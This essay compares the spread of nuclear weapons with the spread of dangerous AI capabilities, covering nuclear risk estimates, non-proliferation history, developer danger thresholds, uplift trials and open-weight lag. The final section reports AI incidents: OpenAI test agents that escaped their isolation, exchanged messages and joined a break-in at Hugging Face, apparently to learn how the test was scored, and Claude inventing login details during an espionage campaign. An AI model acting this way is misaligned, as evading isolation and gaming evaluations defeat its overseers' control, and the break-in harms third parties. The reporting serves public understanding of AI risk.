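If one incident in 100 would become a war, the yearly risk matches Hellman's estimate. If only one in 10,000 would, the risk is a hundred times lower. Both assumptions fit the same list of incidents, and the years without war since 1945 do little to settle which is right. The middle rows correspond to the median expert and the median superforecaster in the 2024 survey. Assuming one incident a year, the median superforecaster's estimate implies that about one incident in 2,000 would end in a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people.

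Better counting of near misses is not enough to estimate the risk of war, because the chance that an incident leads to war depends on how broadly incidents are defined. The 13 cases that Lewis and colleagues chose come to about one every five years, so a yearly risk of 1% would mean a chance of about one in 20 per incident. The 999 first-stage American alarms come to 143 a year, and the same yearly risk would mean about one in 14,000 per alarm. Combining the count from one source with the chance from another can therefore make the estimated risk wrong by a factor of hundreds. Bennett suggests that a more complete list of close calls could help to set a lower bound on nuclear risks, but this would also require a minimum chance of war for each close call. Counts of AI incidents will likewise need an estimate of how likely each incident is to lead to disaster.

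Treating all incidents as equally dangerous causes a further error. The average yearly risk is the sum of each incident's chance of leading to war, divided by the number of years. Suppose that 58 of the 59 incidents each had a one in 10,000 chance, and that the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance, the bottom of Kennedy's range. The sum is 0.0058 + 0.333, or about 0.34, which averages 0.46% a year over 73 years. Cuba accounts for 98% of that. With Bundy's figure of one in 100 for Cuba, the average falls to 0.02%. The choice of estimate for Cuba therefore changes the average about twentyfold, while adding or removing a dozen minor false alarms hardly changes it.

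A caught error is also ambiguous evidence, because it shows both that the error could happen and that something caught it. The weight of each lesson depends on how far the error got. The first check stopped 993 of the 999 first-stage alarms, which is strong evidence that it works on ordinary alarms. The later checks stopped the other six, but by the 95% bound used earlier, six successes out of six are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. An alarm that gets past every check except the last is therefore mostly evidence of danger, because so few alarms have tested the last one.

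The human checks may also fail together. Officers doubted the 1979 alarm partly because relations with Moscow were calm, and Petrov doubted his partly because five missiles made no sense as a first strike. In a crisis, political tension would make an attack seem more likely, so every human check would weaken at the same time. The false alarms that people caught on ordinary days are therefore weak evidence of how many they would catch in a crisis like the one in October 1962.

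## Why so few states built nuclear weapons

All the false alarms and crises since 1945 took place in a world with fewer than a dozen nuclear-armed governments. In the early 1960s many people expected far more. On 21 March 1963, five months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was asked whether there was still any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. He replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He said a president in the 1970s might have to face as many as 25. He assumed that this would make war more likely, which some strategists, such as Kenneth Waltz, later disputed.

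The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier warning by Kennedy that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five did.

| State | First test | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Russia kept the arsenal after 1991 |
| Britain | 1952 | |
| France | 1960 | |
| China | 1964 | |
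| Israel | None acknowledged | Probably had its first weapons by 1967 |
| India | 1974 | Called the 1974 test peaceful; tested weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | None acknowledged | First bomb around 1980; dismantled its arsenal by 1991 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Probably able to build a bomb by the late 1980s |
| North Korea | 2006 | |

There were six nuclear states in 1970 and seven in 1975. Ten states have built nuclear weapons in 81 years, and only one of them, North Korea, has done so since the Cold War ended. But Kennedy's forecast applied only "unless we are successful", so the low count does not prove him wrong. Governments may have prevented the spread he feared, or most states may never have wanted the bomb.

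Some of the dates also depend on what counts as having the bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans describes how American intelligence changed its measure for North Korea. In the 1980s analysts asked whether the country would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s they credited it with actual weapons because it had allegedly accumulated a "significant quantity" of fissile material, roughly enough for one bomb, and meant to use it. The fissile material measure dates North Korea's arrival as a nuclear state more than a decade earlier than the test measure.

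### The states that turned back

Historians count roughly thirty states that at least looked into building a nuclear bomb. Those that stopped did so at different stages and for different reasons.

South Africa went furthest. It enriched its own uranium and had six bombs by 1989, when its new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided to end the programme. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. The white government also wanted to end its isolation and was preparing to negotiate away its monopoly on power. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in 1993.

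Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have used them at will and was never really a nuclear power. Ukraine sent the last of them to Russia in 1996, in return for compensation and for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

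Libya bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but never came close to building a bomb. It gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions and nine months after the invasion of Iraq. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

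South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States for their defence. Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after Washington withdrew one of its two divisions from the country. He arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 when American officials put the alliance in question. Taiwan started work after China's first test. The United States pressured it into stopping in 1977 and again in 1988, the second time after a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States.

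Sweden faced less outside pressure than any of these states. Its scientists could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s, but the governing party was divided and many officers came to believe the bomb would take money from aircraft and tanks. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

### Material that is hard to make and hard to hide

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want around 90%. Enriching uranium that far takes thousands of centrifuges or some other large plant. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor and has to be chemically separated from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes take years and large, specialised buildings, and in the 1970s only a few countries could supply the equipment. So American pressure worked on Park, who had no quick source of plutonium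 without the French plant.

In 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. In response, the main nuclear suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common limits for exports, which made it harder for other states to get the material for a bomb.

Scarcity delayed determined governments but didn't stop them. Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from his employer in the Netherlands, and South Africa developed its own enrichment method. Scarcity also can't explain why Japan, Germany and Canada have no bombs, since they have had the technology for decades. Proliferation, the spread of the weapons to new holders, has been most likely among states with a middle level of industrial capacity, enough to try building a weapon. States that develop past this level without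 building one seldom do so later.

Officials worried from the start that civilian nuclear power would spread the bomb, because the two use much of the same technology. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that they overestimated the danger. A power programme gives a state more of the skills it needs to build a bomb, but it also brings more foreign scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to spot. It also makes sanctions more damaging, because the state now depends on foreign fuel and parts. However, in their review of research on the spread of nuclear weapons, Gartzke and Kroenig describe a finding by Brown and Kaplow that civilian technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, makes proliferation more likely.

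### The treaty and the selection problem

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear states, those that had tested before 1967, and commits them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire the weapons and to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material, known as safeguards. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a single year, at over 1,400 facilities.

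The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks excellent, though two cases qualify it. More than 190 countries have signed, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But Iraq, a member, ran a large secret programme for years, and inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, and they soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

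The larger difficulty is that states choose whether to sign, and those with little interest in nuclear weapons sign most readily. Suppose that 20 of 100 states would like a bomb and that the treaty changes nobody's plans. Of the 80 uninterested states, 76 sign, because they lose nothing by it and get help with reactors. Of the 20 interested states, 8 sign. Half of the interested states, members and non-members alike, later start a weapons programme. That is 4 of the 84 members, or about 5%, and 6 of the 16 non-members, or about 38%. The non-members look about eight times as likely to seek the bomb, although the treaty has had no effect.

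CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes two other kinds of signatory that the treaty would constrain. Some governments want a bomb but sign under pressure from allies, and inspections then make it hard for them to build one. Others sign in good faith, but a later government regrets it and can't expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. Iran may be an example, since the revolutionary government of 1979 inherited the Shah's commitment. Outsiders cannot tell these governments from the uninterested ones, because all of them have a reason to claim they never wanted the weapons.

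This is one reason earlier research gave no clear answer. Of 13 statistical studies, 6 found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the problem. They used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with closely similar non-members. They estimated that the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

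That is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, but matching can only adjust for differences that researchers can measure. The most important difference is how much a government wants a bomb, which is also what it has most reason to hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably restrains some governments, though the true effect may be much smaller than sixfold.

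Even if a treaty only separated the states that didn't want nuclear weapons from the rest, it would still have some value. Kaplow (2015) argues that a state's membership in several such agreements, taken together, gives other governments information about its intentions. A government that feels sure its neighbour isn't building a bomb has less reason to build one itself.

### Guarantees, pressure and sanctions

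The historian Francis Gavin doubts that there has been any real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962, but he thinks highly of American efforts to limit the number of nuclear states. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argued that this was a central aim of American strategy from the beginning of the nuclear age, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening up the world economy. Washington pursued it with treaties, military alliances, arms sales, sanctions, threats and sometimes cooperation with Moscow. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was one instrument among many, and studying it alone misses most of what kept the number of nuclear states low.

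A state has less reason to build nuclear weapons if an ally promises to defend it with its own. Gartzke and Kroenig list this among the findings that match common sense. Park's behaviour fits it closely. He started his programme when some American troops left and stopped when he risked losing the rest.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of sanctions stops some governments from ever starting a nuclear programme, because they expect to lose too much. He considered it misleading to count only the cases where sanctions were imposed, since the governments that faced them had already decided to accept the losses. Pakistan, for example, built the bomb even though the United States cut off its aid more than once. Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that required aid cuts for certain nuclear activities, and Miller found that the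 states that have started programmes since then had little to lose from a break with Washington.

Pressure seems to work less well once a state has a programme. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) examined nuclear reversals from 1945 to 2012 and found that lasting peacetime commitments to cooperate were the most effective way to get a state to scale back its programme. Coercion sometimes worked, but it often risked making the state try harder. This is compatible with Miller's result, because a threat may discourage a government from starting a programme but strengthen the resolve of one that has already invested in a bomb. The finding may also reflect another selection effect, because governments offer partnerships to states that are open to them and use coercion on the harder cases.

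### Governments that did not want a bomb or could not build one

Perhaps most states had no use for a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Such statements need some caution, since the Brazilian navy was then secretly developing uranium enrichment for submarine reactors. The book pairs his remark with a 1974 statement by Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it were satisfied with its conventional arms. Pakistan was not satisfied with them and went ahead with a nuclear programme.

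*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies each case by how severe a threat the state faced, how strong it was compared with its enemies, and how much protection its allies gave. In Monteiro and Debs's theory, few states are in a position to succeed because a state needs both a motive and an opportunity to build the bomb. A weak state under threat has a strong motive, but its enemies may attack before the bomb is ready unless an ally protects it in the meantime. A weak state with a fully reliable ally has that protection but little motive.

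Etel Solingen, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, looks at domestic politics instead. She argues that leaders whose supporters gain from trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear programmes because these would bring sanctions and scare off investors, while leaders whose supporters want protection from the world economy have less to lose. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, write that decisions to abandon nuclear weapons since the 1970s have correlated closely with decisions to embrace the global economy. They describe Park as an early convert to this outward-looking model, in 1964. He still started a weapons programme several years later, so his economic strategy did not stop him wanting a bomb, though it probably made American threats harder to resist.

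The type of government also matters. Way and Weeks (2012) argue that personal dictators have stronger motives to seek the bomb, including protecting their own hold on power, and face fewer checks from a party or an army. But Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), argues that these rulers are bad at building it, because they interfere with their scientists, reward loyalty over skill and demand quick results. Gaddafi's Libya fits both arguments. He sought a bomb for three decades, and when he gave up, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its crates.

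### How well the models predict

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) was one of two studies that set the pattern for statistical research on proliferation. It divided the path to the bomb into three stages and used hazard models to estimate the yearly probability of reaching each one, the same kind of measure as the yearly risk of nuclear war. It found that economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great-power security guarantee and weak ties to the world economy were all associated with proliferation.

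Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), studied why states start weapons programmes separately from why they succeed in getting a weapon. In practice, a state has always needed a programme before it could get a weapon (Jo and Gartzke 2006, *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*). Threats and technical ability helped to explain which states started programmes, while threats, economic strength and domestic politics helped to explain which states got weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke did not find that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide.

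These results are plausible but fragile. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had called significant. He re-estimated each variable's effect alongside many combinations of the others to see whether it persisted. He also fitted models to part of the data and checked how well they predicted the rest. Finally, he used random forests, which combine many decision trees and can find relationships that standard models miss. Most of the variables did not strongly explain the existing pattern of proliferation, and even more failed to improve predictions.

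The weakness of the statistical models is unsurprising, since they have only ten successful cases and 31 candidate causes. Adding one state to the list, or moving the start of one secret programme by a few years, can change a result. Solingen and Malnight agree with Bell that the models are weak, and stress his point that a weak correlation does not show that a factor has no effect. Threats, for example, influence a decision only through what leaders believe, and a count of military disputes is a poor measure of those beliefs. Solingen and Malnight also note that the 31 variables leave out Solingen's own explanation, the political strength of coalitions that want an open economy. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, adds that most models assume the same causes operated in 2010 as in 1945, although the technology is now easier to get and the Non-Proliferation Treaty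 exists.

Nobody can therefore say what share of the restraint came from the treaty and what share from American alliances. Case histories help more, and in most of those above several causes pushed toward restraint. South Korea's leaders, for example, faced a threat from the United States, depended on an imported plant and had an export economy to protect.

### Force, and Iran since 2025

Governments have also tried to stop proliferation by bombing. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq responded by putting far more people and money into secret enrichment, which continued until the 1991 war and the inspections that followed.

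Iran is the largest test of this method so far. In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war, and the two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Before the first strikes, IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran then shut them out of the bombed sites, and they have since had access only to the Bushehr power plant. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels.

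Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran has long denied wanting nuclear weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

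President Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but there is little public evidence either way. The strikes surely damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but they also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium it already had. If Iran builds a bomb, it could be much harder to detect in advance than in May 2025.

### The treaty and the alliances in 2026

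The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference, held over four weeks in April and May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States and Iran clashed throughout, and the chairman did not say who had blocked agreement, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that by the last day, negotiators had removed any mention of ridding the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons. They had also removed a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START. That treaty, the last one limiting the two countries' arsenals, had expired in February.

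It is debatable how much the failure of the 11th NPT Review Conference matters. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that such meetings should not focus on regional disputes. The treaty survived the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005, which also ended without agreement, and its obligations do not lapse when a conference fails. But members last agreed on a final document in 2010, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds the same divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy six months after the latest conference.

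Doubts about American guarantees may be more serious, because they affect states that could build a bomb quickly. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said publicly that his country might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew worse. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Washington promised closer consultation on nuclear planning. Polls regularly find that around 70% of South Koreans favour a national bomb. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons, as European governments began to doubt that the United States would defend them. None of this amounts to a weapons programme, but if Singh and Way are right that guarantees make states less likely to seek the bomb, a long period of doubt should raise the yearly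 chance that a programme begins.

### What the restraint depended on

Several conditions made all these tools effective, and none was guaranteed. Few countries could supply the plants, so an agreement among a dozen or so governments covered most of the market. The Khan network showed how quickly one leak could undo this, because it supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. (Whether advanced computer chips could play the same part for AI is a separate question.)

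The bottleneck was also visible. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, take years to build and consume materials that inspectors can measure. Outsiders missed some of these facilities, as in Iraq, but they usually had years to find out and respond.

Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other states from building nuclear weapons, and they drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, which joined other governments in pressing South Africa to abandon the test. The governments that did help other states' nuclear programs mostly put an ally or a rivalry ahead of preventing proliferation. The Soviet Union helped China until about 1960, France helped Israel, and China helped Pakistan. Cooperation to prevent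 proliferation is harder when great powers are more hostile to each other or when there are more of them.

Finally, governments had decades to build the institutions that limited proliferation. The IAEA was founded in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, nuclear suppliers organised after 1974, and stronger inspections followed in 1997, after inspectors had missed Iraq's programme. Six states had nuclear weapons before the treaty took effect. A slow AI takeoff could plausibly last ten years, and ten years after Hiroshima there was still no inspection agency.

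## Who holds dangerous AI, and what has gone wrong so far

When a state tests a nuclear weapon, seismometers around the world record the explosion, and everyone learns that the state has the bomb. There is no comparable signal when an AI model becomes dangerous. The companies that build the most capable models judge this themselves, by comparing test results with thresholds they set in advance. In 2026 OpenAI declared that one of its models had crossed such a threshold, and Anthropic treated several of its models as if they had.

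### What the developers count as dangerous

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The highest grade in cybersecurity is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this grade if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, with no human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

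OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

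Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

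Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model is at CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it only if it could stand in for rare human expertise. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as CB-1 but not CB-2 in the summaries on its Transparency Hub. It writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it assumes that its stronger models do and adds safeguards to match. By October it was applying the same assumption to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for routine work.

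Anthropic's evidence that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 comes mainly from experts who tried to use the model for weapons-related research. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. But it may fall only slightly short. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* called the same conclusion about Mythos 5, an earlier model, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

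The threshold had changed shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of the company's policies, the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers sounds closer to the old wording than to the new. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1, notes that the finding depends heavily on tests that need many human participants, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

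These thresholds are the best available markers of dangerous AI, but each company wrote its own, ran most of the tests and announced the result, so the announcements are more like a government's statements about its own arsenal than an inspector's report.

### What novices gained in the laboratory

A CB-1 model is supposed to help people with little training, which researchers can test directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that carried a gene for a glowing protein.

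The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and on average got further through the procedures. They did no better at assembling DNA, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

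The result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because too few participants succeeded for the trial to have much power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the real rates were much lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and they warn against treating their figures as a worst case for newer models.

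The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under stricter protections a month earlier because the company could not rule out that the model would help make such weapons. So a company's decision to treat a model as dangerous does not show that novices can do dangerous things with it.

The gains are much larger for work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. The review concludes that AI may help much more with analysis than with physical work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models now beat PhD-level experts at answering open questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. A person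 can therefore get better advice from a model than from an expert but still lack the manual skill to follow it.

A trial from November 2026 adds little evidence. Reflection, an AI developer, had novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, with help from either its new Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the small sample included a large outlier and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which a small comparison between two models can't establish, since both might have helped equally. The trial was meant to measure the extra risk from releasing Beam when Kimi K3 was already available. If every developer measures risk this way, each release can look harmless while the total risk rises.

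### Four kinds of holder

Frontier developers are the clearest holders of dangerous AI, because they can use its capabilities at will. OpenAI's staff and internal systems can run Astra without the limits placed on customers, and Anthropic runs its dangerous-capability tests on models without the usual safeguards. Only a handful of companies can do this, about as many as there are nuclear powers.

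Customers use the same models behind safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, filters that look for dangerous requests, and account bans. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. Filters and monitoring would stop some of the attempts that the model didn't refuse, so an ordinary customer holds dangerous AI only when all of these safeguards fail together.

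Some customers can use AI models with fewer limits. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through a programme for defenders. Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences and is available only to approved users. Customers with this access are close to being holders of dangerous AI, and neither company has published how many there are.

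Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, holds it outright. They can run it privately, and nobody can monitor them, cut them off or take the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, stresses that this loss of control is permanent and that users can often undo a model's training to refuse. Safeguards hardly interfered during the tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber tasks without any resistance.

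Thieves are the hardest to count, because a developer whose model was copied would still have its own copy and might not notice. Someone who copied a frontier developer's parameters would have its best model without any safeguards. Companies are taking this possibility seriously. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, that it now encrypts the saved copies of its models and isolates the systems they run on.

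The number of holders therefore depends on the level of capability. An AI as good at cyberattacks as Astra is held by its developer, some approved customers, perhaps a rival or two, and anyone who has stolen it. An AI as good as the best closed models of early 2026 can be held by anyone with enough computing power to run it. How long a capability has only a few holders depends on how long it takes to become downloadable.

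### How quickly the capability spreads

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. It combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. This standard is lenient, and the lag would be six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

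The gap in scores supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI gives two more reasons why four months may be too short. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

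AISI measured the lag more directly for cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The largest network required a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

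| Measured by | What the test covered | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
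| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's researchers regard the network results as the weaker evidence because they had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders reacting to the attack. The researchers may have slightly underestimated the open models because they did not tune them for the tests. They warn that their figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The lag may have grown again, since Kimi K3, the next leading open model, was well behind the best American models, and the October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is at the upper end of AISI's range.

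If a lag of four to seven months held for Astra, anyone would be able to download a model with Critical cyber abilities starting sometime between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection based on models that had not made the April jump. Even a two-year lag would be half as long as the American nuclear monopoly.

The cost of using a given capability is falling too. Someone who downloads a model pays only for computing time, not for training. At list prices, a long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models could always solve, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, 45 times less. This gap overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because it fell well behind on the simulated network. AISI also ran the open models through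 other providers, so the actual costs may differ. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the code of the fix becomes public before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had previously relied on such attacks being slow to develop and on few people having the skill to develop them.

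### The incidents so far

No AI system has yet caused mass harm, but several have broken into real organisations. In the first widely reported case, a customer misused the AI. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only at a few key decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, which slowed the attackers down. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check the account.

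The most serious case of 2026 involved no malicious user. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could develop cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

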